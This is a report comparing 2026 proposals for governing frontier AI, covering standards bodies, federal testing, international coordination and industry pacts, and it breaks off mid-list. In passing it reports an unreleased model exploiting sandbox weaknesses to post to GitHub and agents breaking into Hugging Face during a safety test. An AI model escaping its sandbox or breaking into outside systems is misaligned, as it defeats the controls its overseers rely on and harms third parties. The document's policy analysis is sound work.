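# Governing frontier AI: a standards body, global coordination and industry self-regulation compared

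## What governing frontier AI involves: control, monitoring and trust

Frontier AI governance is the mix of laws, institutions and promises that governments and companies use to try to limit the dangers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. In 2026 that means systems such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, which write software, carry out research tasks and act as agents, taking many steps on a computer without a person approving each one. The companies that develop them are called frontier labs. Policymakers worry mainly about large-scale cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons, and the loss of human control over the models.

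In the summer of 2026, the heads of three rival labs, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, each wrote a plan for how the world should govern frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the three plans. All three want someone outside the lab to examine a frontier model before its public release, but they disagree on whether government should have the final say.

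There are few labs to govern. On 29 September 2026, President Trump gathered the leading American ones at one table to sign a one-page safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that six companies signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips the others train on. But no American pact binds the Chinese company Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model had startled the industry in July (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

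### Where the frontier begins

A rule for frontier models must specify which models it covers. One way is to set a compute threshold, so that the rule covers any model trained with more than a certain amount of arithmetic. Engineers train a model by repeatedly passing data through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. They measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a standard language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the threshold of 10²⁵ that the European Union set in its AI Act in 2024, but below the 10²⁶ that California set in its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025.

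A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, so a compute rule can apply before the model exists. But compute measures the effort put into training, and as training methods improve, models need less compute to reach the same ability. A fixed threshold then starts to miss capable models. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes using a compute threshold to decide which models must be tested.

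The alternative is a threshold based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposes counting a model as "Frontier-class" once it reaches certain scores on benchmarks that a new standards body chooses and updates. Models below those scores would be exempt. This threshold comes closer to what people fear, but nobody can run a benchmark on a model that doesn't exist yet, and tests become less useful as models master them (Hassabis would refresh the evaluations perhaps every quarter at first). Hassabis expects the frontier label to carry "significant prestige", which may be true while it brings only a voluntary review, but labs might have a reason to score badly once the label can keep a product out of the American market.

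Whoever picks the benchmarks also decides which developers the rules cover. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would write its own benchmarks, and Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. Critics of the labs' plans already fear regulatory capture, in which firms steer the body that regulates them. Capture could easily start with control over the definition of "frontier".

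### One model, from training to release

Development means training a model and using it inside the company, while deployment means making it available to outsiders. Under several of the 2026 proposals, the strongest powers apply when a model moves from development to deployment.

The lab first needs many thousands of chips in a data centre. At this stage, a government could restrict chip sales or require notice of large training runs. Training then takes weeks or months, and outsiders rarely see any of it. An inspector with access could check whether the lab follows its own safety procedures. A law could also limit how fast the lab advances. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes "speed limits" among its principles for legislation.

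Next the lab's own staff use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. In June Amodei wrote that models were already producing most of the code at major AI companies. By September he thought progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement.

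Testing overlaps with internal use. The lab's staff test the model for dangerous abilities, and outsiders may also test it. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Hassabis proposes that labs give their models to a standards body up to 30 days before release.

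A government could refuse permission to release a model. After release, the options depend on how the lab released it. The company can switch off a model that customers reach over the internet, but if it published the parameters, making it an open-weight model, copies spread and nobody can recall them. Amodei wants unsafe releases "blocked or reversed", but an open-weight release can only be blocked.

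Even a rule on release that works perfectly only stops a company from selling a model that fails its test. The model stays on the company's servers, where staff may still use it, including to help with the next training run. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use over safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), yet Amodei wrote that it had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Later in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. The break-in happened during a safety test, 李 reports, so a rule about what customers may buy would not have applied.

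In his June proposal, Amodei wants testers to look at four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The gap is clearest for automated research. Keeping a model from the public does a lot to stop criminals from misusing it, but the lab can still use the model for automated research inside the company. The proposal also covers the company's internal conduct through security standards and prompt incident reports, but its power to stop a model applies only to deployment.

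A release rule still affects development indirectly. Training is expensive, and a lab that cannot sell a model has less money and less reason to train another. The effect depends on what the lab wanted the model for, and is small if the lab mainly wanted a research tool.

### Who can say stop, who can see, and whose word counts

Control is the power to stop or change what a lab does, and the main question about any proposal is who has that power. Anthropic itself had it when it first held back Mythos.

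Monitoring is how people outside a lab learn what it is doing, which raises the question of who can see and how much. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August 2026 the White House went through its framework for vetting frontier models with the companies but kept the text from the public. Only officials and a select group of firms know how models will be examined.

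People rely on trust when they must take someone's word for what they cannot check or enforce. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Control, monitoring and trust are easy to confuse, but a gain in one does not guarantee a gain in another. The August framework lets the government review models, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as voluntary, so officials can examine a model but cannot block its release. In September Amodei offered to embed outside evaluators with the same kind of ongoing access as employees. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model, and so learn much more than a pre-release test could show them, but the decision to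 stop would remain with the company. Conversely, an agency might have a full legal veto over release and still depend on the lab to report that a model had crossed the threshold.

The White House Accord relies most on trust. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu, and courts do not enforce moral obligations. The signatories do accept "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, which would be real monitoring if the companies carry it out.

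### Four kinds of institution

People debating AI often conflate institutions with very different powers. A licensing agency is part of the government. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has statutory power to certify aircraft designs in the United States, so manufacturers cannot opt out. In June, Amodei used the FAA as his model for regulating AI, but suggested that the government might leave the examining to private organisations that it authorises and inspects.

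A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry, often under a government agency. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American securities brokers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes FINRA as private, industry-funded and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The law generally requires brokers to join FINRA before they deal with the public. Hassabis wants a similar body for AI. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a market-access condition, meaning that a frontier model would have to pass before anyone deployed it in the United States.

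A voluntary standards body writes tests and requirements but cannot make anyone follow them. AI already has several such bodies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* mentions a joint committee of the two big international standards organisations, a consortium under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI helped to found. Their standards gain force when a law or a large customer requires them. When AI executives offered to share standard-setting with the G7 governments in the summer of 2026, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting, provided that government and civil society had a place in the process and the results were enforceable.

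An international organisation's members are states, and it has only the authority they give it. Altman told a summit in India in 2026 that the world may need "something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. In a Financial Times article on 1 July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would make AI technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva the same month, and China hopes to build an alternative set of institutions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

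The names of these institutions can be misleading. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three labs modelled SAFA on FINRA. They intend to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. But FINRA's power over brokers comes from the SEC and the law behind it. Without equivalent backing, SAFA would be a voluntary standards body, because a lab that disliked a ruling could leave.

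### Why no lab slows down alone

Suppose that every lab would prefer that all of them slow down and spend the time on safety. A lab that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rivals, and it barely reduces the danger because the rivals carry on. So each lab keeps going and says, perhaps sincerely, that it would slow down if the others did. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone acts sensibly but together they produce an outcome that none of them wanted.

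The labs' leaders describe their own position in similar terms. Hassabis writes of an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race", and would let his standards body coordinate a slowdown in development if things became serious enough. Amodei organizes his September plan by how many others have to agree. Anthropic can admit embedded evaluators on its own, but limiting the pace of progress requires agreement from the other companies in democratic countries. It also requires government support, since some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. For a worldwide arrangement, authoritarian states would have to agree as well. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as appealing partly because the labs would gain time without giving up commercial advantage.

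In November Amodei argued that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a race to the top. He says that recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because a lab that stays in front to set an example also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence. The evidence about recruiting is Amodei's own account. The effect he describes also fits some kinds of safety measure better than others, because a company can copy a rival's testing procedure without falling behind but risks falling behind if it slows down.

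A lab's promise to slow down if the others do is also of little use if it cannot see what they are doing. Amodei therefore considers embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, even though they would have no power to stop anything.

### The main proposals of 2026

| Author | Date | Model institution | Who could say stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | June 2026 | FAA | The US government, over release |
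| Altman | 1 July 2026 | IAEA | The US-led forum, by withholding technology from those who break its rules |
| Hassabis | 14 July 2026 | FINRA | At first only the lab; later the standards body, over release in the United States |
| Amodei | September 2026 | Bank supervisors who work inside banks | The lab, until companies and governments agree on limits |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (SAFA) | September 2026, as a plan | FINRA, without an agency above it | The member companies |
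| The White House and six companies (the Accord) | 29 September 2026 | None; Trump compared the pact to a constitution | The companies that signed |
| Amodei | November 2026 | None; an outline for legislation | Government, by a law that would also limit the speed of development |

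## Proposals for testing models before release: a standards body or a federal agency

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a paper on how someone outside a lab should test a frontier model before its release. Amodei and Anthropic followed with their own proposals on 10 June, and Hassabis with an essay on 14 July. The three proposals differ on what should happen when a model does badly. Hassabis would eventually keep it off the American market, Anthropic would let a federal agency act under narrow conditions, and OpenAI would leave the decision to the company.

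### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis wants a private body under federal oversight. Industry would pay most of its costs. He expects these to be substantial because the body would compete with the labs for staff and need a lot of computing power for its tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He went further in an interview with Axios, describing a board with an independent majority that included winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

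The body would first choose the benchmarks that make a model "Frontier-class". It would encourage any lab with such a model to publish technical details, secure its systems, vet key staff and pay for safety research. The lab would also volunteer each frontier model for review "up to 30 days before release". That is a ceiling, so a lab that handed over its model a week before launch would comply. (Kahn gives the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule.)

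Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas, with help on national security from federal agencies and the US national laboratories. They would also check whether a model tries to get around its safety guardrails, whether it shows signs of deception, and whether people can still read its written reasoning. At first the AI labs would help develop the tests, which the standards body would update perhaps every quarter. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret from the labs, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them well without making it any safer.

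Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them to enter the American market. Hassabis mentions a possible coordinated slowdown in only part of a sentence. He does not explain who would decide that it was necessary, or what would happen to a lab that refused.

His company, Google, had proposed a similar body a month earlier in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which calls it a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Google would start with annual audits by professional audit firms, which would check only whether a lab had followed its own published safety rules. Audits against common standards would follow once the body had them.

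### Anthropic's plan for a federal power to block

Amodei compares frontier models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which the modern economy needs but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Until 2026 Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules.

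Anthropic (2026) turned this into a proposal for legislation, the Advanced AI Framework. It covers companies that develop models needing more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models for the four risks in Amodei's essay: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. With each materially more capable model, they would publish a system card describing its abilities and safeguards. They would also publish a report on their overall level of risk at least every six months.

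Each company would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, get access to the company's most capable models and question the company about them. It would then publish its own view of the risk and say whether the company had good reason for its redactions. The company could protect confidential information but could not otherwise restrict what the evaluator published.

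On enforcement, Anthropic offers policymakers a menu. The main option lets an agency act in four situations:

- The company has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's risk assessment or the evaluator found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

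The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Companies that skipped evaluations or failed to report incidents would face separate civil penalties, which would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

Anthropic also lists safeguards against political misuse of the agency. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders for imminent dangers. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could get a fast review by a judge. Another option would forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk.

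These limits make the plan weaker than Amodei's comparison with the FAA suggests, because nobody would have to approve a model before release. If Congress adopted the last safeguard, officials who thought a model was dangerous could do nothing as long as the paperwork was in order and neither the company nor its evaluator had found a significant risk. The plan's effectiveness would then depend almost entirely on the quality of the evaluator.

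Amodei calls his option of authorised private evaluators "regulatory markets", an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. In their scheme, the government decides the outcome and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods. The Cato Institute (2026) outlined a similar scheme, with accredited evaluators to test models before deployment and monitor them afterwards.

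The obvious weakness of a market in regulators is that a company may choose a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, especially when the stakes are high. That would deal with the problem, but it would also remove much of the competition the market was meant to create.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

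OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, do the testing. Congress would first make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had the capacity, companies would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation before releasing them to the public. CAISI could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The company would decide whether to release the model, then disclose CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

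OpenAI argues in the same paper that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes federal testing as a way to prevent harm. Both aims are hard to reconcile with an evaluator that cannot stop a release.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviews the paper provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and concludes that "mandatory" here comes close to "advisory". A company that ignored a warning would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. Khan thinks that could work for most risks, but a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. She also notes that the deadline makes the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. That change seems to add little burden, since it would not delay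 companies when CAISI finished on time.

OpenAI asks for more checks between releases than Hassabis does. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine a lab's progress towards recursive self-improvement, its most capable internal models, its security and its internal monitoring. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once the federal system is in place, while Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal. Khan worries that Congress could override state laws before the tests that would replace them are ready, since the override takes one vote and the tests may take years to develop.

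### Control, monitoring and trust compared

| | Hassabis | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that reach benchmark scores | Those above 10²⁵ FLOP, from large companies | The "most capable", with thresholds still to come |
| Who tests | The standards body, with federal help | The developer, then an outside evaluator | CAISI |
| Who pays | Mostly industry | The developer, a common fund or the government | The government |
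| Who can stop a release | At first the lab; later the standards body | An agency or a court, after a violation | The lab |
| Who sees the findings | The standards body; nothing on publication | The public, apart from redactions | The public, through the lab |

Hassabis's plan would eventually control release most firmly, because a lab would have to pass the tests before releasing a model, but for an unknown period before that requirement began, the plan would not control release at all. Anthropic's proposal would give outsiders the best view of a lab's reasoning. Under OpenAI's plan, the public would know that a government body had examined the model, but would still have to trust the company to act on the results.

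Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, urged the Senate to adopt "preflight testing" in 2023. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he calls the FINRA model "excellent", provided that the body is transparent and independent. Hassabis's proposal meets the independence condition at least in part, because it includes independent experts. On transparency, he would only encourage labs to publish technical details about their models, and Google would keep the final audit reports confidential.

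Some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help attackers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* also warns that a body with early access to every lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. But the body could address both concerns and still announce which models had failed and how long it had spent testing each one.

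### What 30 days of testing can show

The Council on Foreign Relations article, by three specialists including former AI chiefs at the National Security Agency and the US standards institute, argues that the science of assessing frontier models is not settled. Models become too capable for existing benchmarks to measure, testers do not report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate becomes less reliable once the developer changes the system.

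Some dangers are harder to test for than others. In cybersecurity, testers can give a model a copy of real software and see whether it breaks in. A biological test has to stop well short of a weapon, so testers must infer the danger from safer tasks. Khan finds no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. A 30-day review might therefore assess hacking well and loss of control poorly, and a single "pass" would hide the difference.

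More testing time would not always help. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was instructed to post a result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although the company was running it in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, then posted the result. OpenAI said its existing evaluations had not captured the risks of agents that work for so long, and it paused deployment of the model while it developed new safeguards. A 30-day testing period leaves ample time for an hour-long run, but testers would also need evaluations that cover this kind of behaviour. Hassabis's quarterly updates would help only after somebody had seen the problem.

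A month is probably enough to run the existing tests. A clear failure would be a good reason to hold a model back, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### Whether a body can fail the labs that pay for it

The Council on Foreign Relations paper compares a standards body funded by AI labs to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. The comparison is fair for a voluntary body, because a lab that disliked a result could withdraw its money and its models. With so few labs paying, each withdrawal would significantly reduce the body's funding.

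*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, April 2026) would fund a standards body through compulsory fees, collected from the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. Independent members of its board would outnumber industry members by two or three, and a government supervisor could enforce the rules itself if the body was too lenient. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would instead spend industry money on shared testing equipment and keep it away from the people who define what "safe" means.

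Khan questions whether the examiners need to be private. Outside assessors are useful when there are too many assessments for a government to handle, but there are only about five frontier labs. Government testers would take no fees from the labs and would work closer to classified information. The main problem would be paying them enough. A draft House bill implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, and Thomas puts the annual cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million, so the whole budget would pay for about 100 of them. Thomas argues that Congress doesn't in practice let agencies pay such salaries, and that this is one reason it uses self-regulatory organisations in technical fields.

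He also thinks a private board would be safer from politics, now that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. CAISI's recent history supports this view. According to Kahn, the Trump administration replaced its first choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic, and the next director resigned in July after about three months. A body funded by the labs could still fail their models, but only if the labs had to belong to it, could not withhold their fees and faced a supervisor willing to step in. None of these conditions would hold in the voluntary phase that Hassabis wants to start with.

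### Regulatory capture and the "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, an investor and formerly the White House's "AI czar", accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily meet and that would shut out startups and open-source developers. Amodei replied on X in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

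The June framework exempts startups, but a company could meet its revenue test with less than a hundredth of Anthropic's own revenue, which had reached a rate of about $65 billion a year by August. The company would then have to pay for evaluators, regular reports and security tests, and those costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's size. Khan describes a similar problem in OpenAI's plan as a "tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier. Thomas considers the costs of taking part small compared with those of frontier-scale computing. That is probably right for any company that can train a frontier model, so the expense alone looks like a weak barrier to entry.

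Influence over the tests is a more serious form of capture. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with the labs on methods for measuring recursive self-improvement, using figures the labs supply. Khan argues that whoever defines that benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law based on industry's benchmarks would in effect be set by industry. She accepts that the labs must contribute, since they employ most of the experts, but wants a public body to publish the methods and make the final decisions about them.

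The labs' plans also influence which harms get attention. Tech Policy Press's *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* raises this objection to Google's plan, which would leave most everyday harms to existing law. However, a new body could carry out a narrow task more easily, and existing law is more useful to regulators for dealing with fraud or discrimination than for dealing with a model that its developer cannot control.

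After Amodei's post, Sacks called the idea of an AI agency a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and said China would not impose the same limits on itself. Kahn answers that most people support licensing drivers, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The second point does not answer Sacks's objection, because labelling rules do not delay a new model.

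Other parts of the plans address Sacks's concerns better. With about five labs, the queue should be short, although it would grow if every update needed a new test. Hassabis would require a pass only for the American market, so an American lab could sell its model abroad while it waited. This would limit the damage to competition, but people elsewhere might get the model before anyone had finished testing it.

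Sacks had been kinder about Hassabis's plan in July, saying it had merit and was better than direct government regulation, according to Kahn. But mandatory approval by a private body would create the same queue as mandatory approval by an agency, so Sacks seems to object mainly to who runs the process.

### From voluntary review to law

Hassabis writes that a formal requirement "could quickly follow" the voluntary phase. He sets no date and does not say who would judge whether the tests were good enough. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary phase but said the plan needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

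Microsoft's chief executive quickly endorsed the idea, and both Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described policymakers and executives as searching for something between free markets and top-down control. By 20 July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

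The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed a draft White House order to create a public-private regulator. Officials reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Hassabis had hoped that voluntary testing would lead to a legal requirement, but the prospect of voluntary standards gave the government a reason to wait.

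Compulsory membership would need a law, as would a lasting exemption from the antitrust rules that limit cooperation between competitors. Thomas suggests that until then the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, and could make federal purchases depend on meeting the standards.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It is the only one with support from both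 parties, though it has just one Republican sponsor. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Binding rules may well come, but these bills would put a government agency in charge from the start, without waiting for a private body to prove itself.

### Models in use before release

In August OpenAI disclosed that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it had paused parts of its training for two weeks. According to Kahn, the company also introduced new safety controls, partly because of the break-in and partly because an unreleased model called Astra posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's own safety rules.

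The summer's plans mostly address companies' internal use of their models by calling for more reporting. Anthropic wants the six-monthly reports to cover any internal model that is substantially riskier than those on sale. Its reporting rules mention "internal deployment", but its penalties and bans mention only "deployment", so whoever drafts the law would have to decide whether an agency could stop a company from using its own model. OpenAI would have assessors report on internal models to CAISI, which could advise the government but not halt the work. Hassabis proposes only a possible slowdown.

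Stronger proposals would also cover models used only by the developer's staff. Thomas would require these models to pass safety tests, and the SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal deployment. The Act would also give CAISI control over development, by letting it require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

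A rule requiring tests before internal use is harder to write than one requiring tests before release. A release happens publicly on a specific date, but internal use starts gradually as staff try out unfinished versions of a model, and there are far more versions than products. A workable law might require the test at a definite step, such as the first time a lab lets a model run experiments without a person approving each one. Inspectors would still need to be inside the company to know when that happened.

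### Open-weight and foreign models

Hassabis would apply his rules to every frontier-class model, wherever it came from and whether or not its developer published the weights. He told Axios that within 18 months open models might have today's hacking abilities, along with much more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. Anthropic's framework could miss such a model, because a foreign lab that gave its weights away and spent less than $1 billion a year on research might fall below both company-size tests. Benchmarks would still identify the model because they measure its abilities rather than the size of the company.

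It is easier to write a law that covers foreign models than to keep them out of the country. Thomas would bar American cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model until the private regulator had certified it. For open-weight models, he proposes publicly funded tests and a public register of those that pass. Any business that deployed one would have to declare that it had not weakened the safeguards. He admits that a determined user could still get an unregistered model, but expects the rules to reach most business use, which he considers the source of much of the risk. That may be true of accidents, but someone planning an attack would download a copy from elsewhere.

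Kahn points out that a market-access condition also cannot constrain a government that builds a model for its own army. Even friendly governments may object to the arrangement. The EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan would probably be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set the world's standards, according to the Council on Foreign Relations paper. Thomas would give foreign companies no vote in that body. Google hopes that other countries will automatically accept the American body's approvals. Thomas describes a more equal version, in which each country tests its own companies' models and recognises the others' decisions. Either way, governments would first have to trust one another's tests.

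## Proposals for international coordination

An American testing body could keep a model off the American market, but it would have no authority over a lab in Paris or Beijing. In the Financial Times in July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would be international from the start and would share AI technology with countries and companies that follow its rules. Government officials and independent technical experts would set the standards and assess what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are.

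### Altman's forum

Altman wrote that the forum could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely, according to SiliconANGLE. He modeled it on aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA, which give international bodies very different powers. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites, while the bodies that set financial standards rely on each country's regulators to apply them. If the forum followed the financial model, inspectors from outside a country might never enter its labs.

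The forum would put pressure on its members mainly through access to the technology. That would work on countries that want to use American models, but much less well on the labs that make them, since OpenAI would lose nothing if the forum denied it access to its own models. If "the technology" includes chips, the forum could put pressure on labs too, but the governments of the countries that make the chips would have to stop the sales.

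US allies had a new reason to want guaranteed access to frontier models. The Trump administration cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before AI executives had lunch with the G7 leaders in France on 17 June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). After the lunch, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters he hoped common standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". Members of the forum would have to trust the US government not to withdraw that access for reasons unrelated to safety.

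The standards might also start from American law. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a US-led global framework.

### From an inspectorate to a forum

In OpenAI's first proposal, *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international authority over every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether labs met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed their models. The founders thought this might be feasible because the authority could track computing power and energy use. They also wanted the leading projects to coordinate, either by joining one project under several governments or by agreeing to limit how much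 capability grew each year. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted instead that several institutions would each do part of the work.

OpenAI's position on who should belong to an international AI body has varied. In July 2024 Altman called for "democratic AI" to defeat "authoritarian AI" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*). In a speech in New Delhi in February 2026, he again raised the idea of a body like the IAEA and stressed that it must be able to respond quickly to changing circumstances, according to Outlook India. By May the company supported a US-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*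 (2026), citing Bloomberg. A month later, after the G7 lunch, Lehane spoke of a forum for "the different democratic countries".

In early June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an international organisation should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). That goal makes membership important. A group of democracies could agree on how to test models, but it could not deliver a worldwide slowdown because some of the strongest competitors would be outside it.

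On 23 September Altman addressed the UN Security Council, at its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He asked for rapid reporting of incidents and for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, also reports him saying that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control.

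That principle applies before training, so it goes further than any of the summer's plans for testing models before release. But without an outside judge, each company would decide whether its case was strong enough. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Amodei also promised to slow down as much as safety required. Both companies had released new models in the previous week, after their latest calls to pace frontier development, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

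### Certifying countries

The most detailed account of how access could enforce international rules dates from 2023. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, leaving each country to regulate its own companies. The system would work in five steps:

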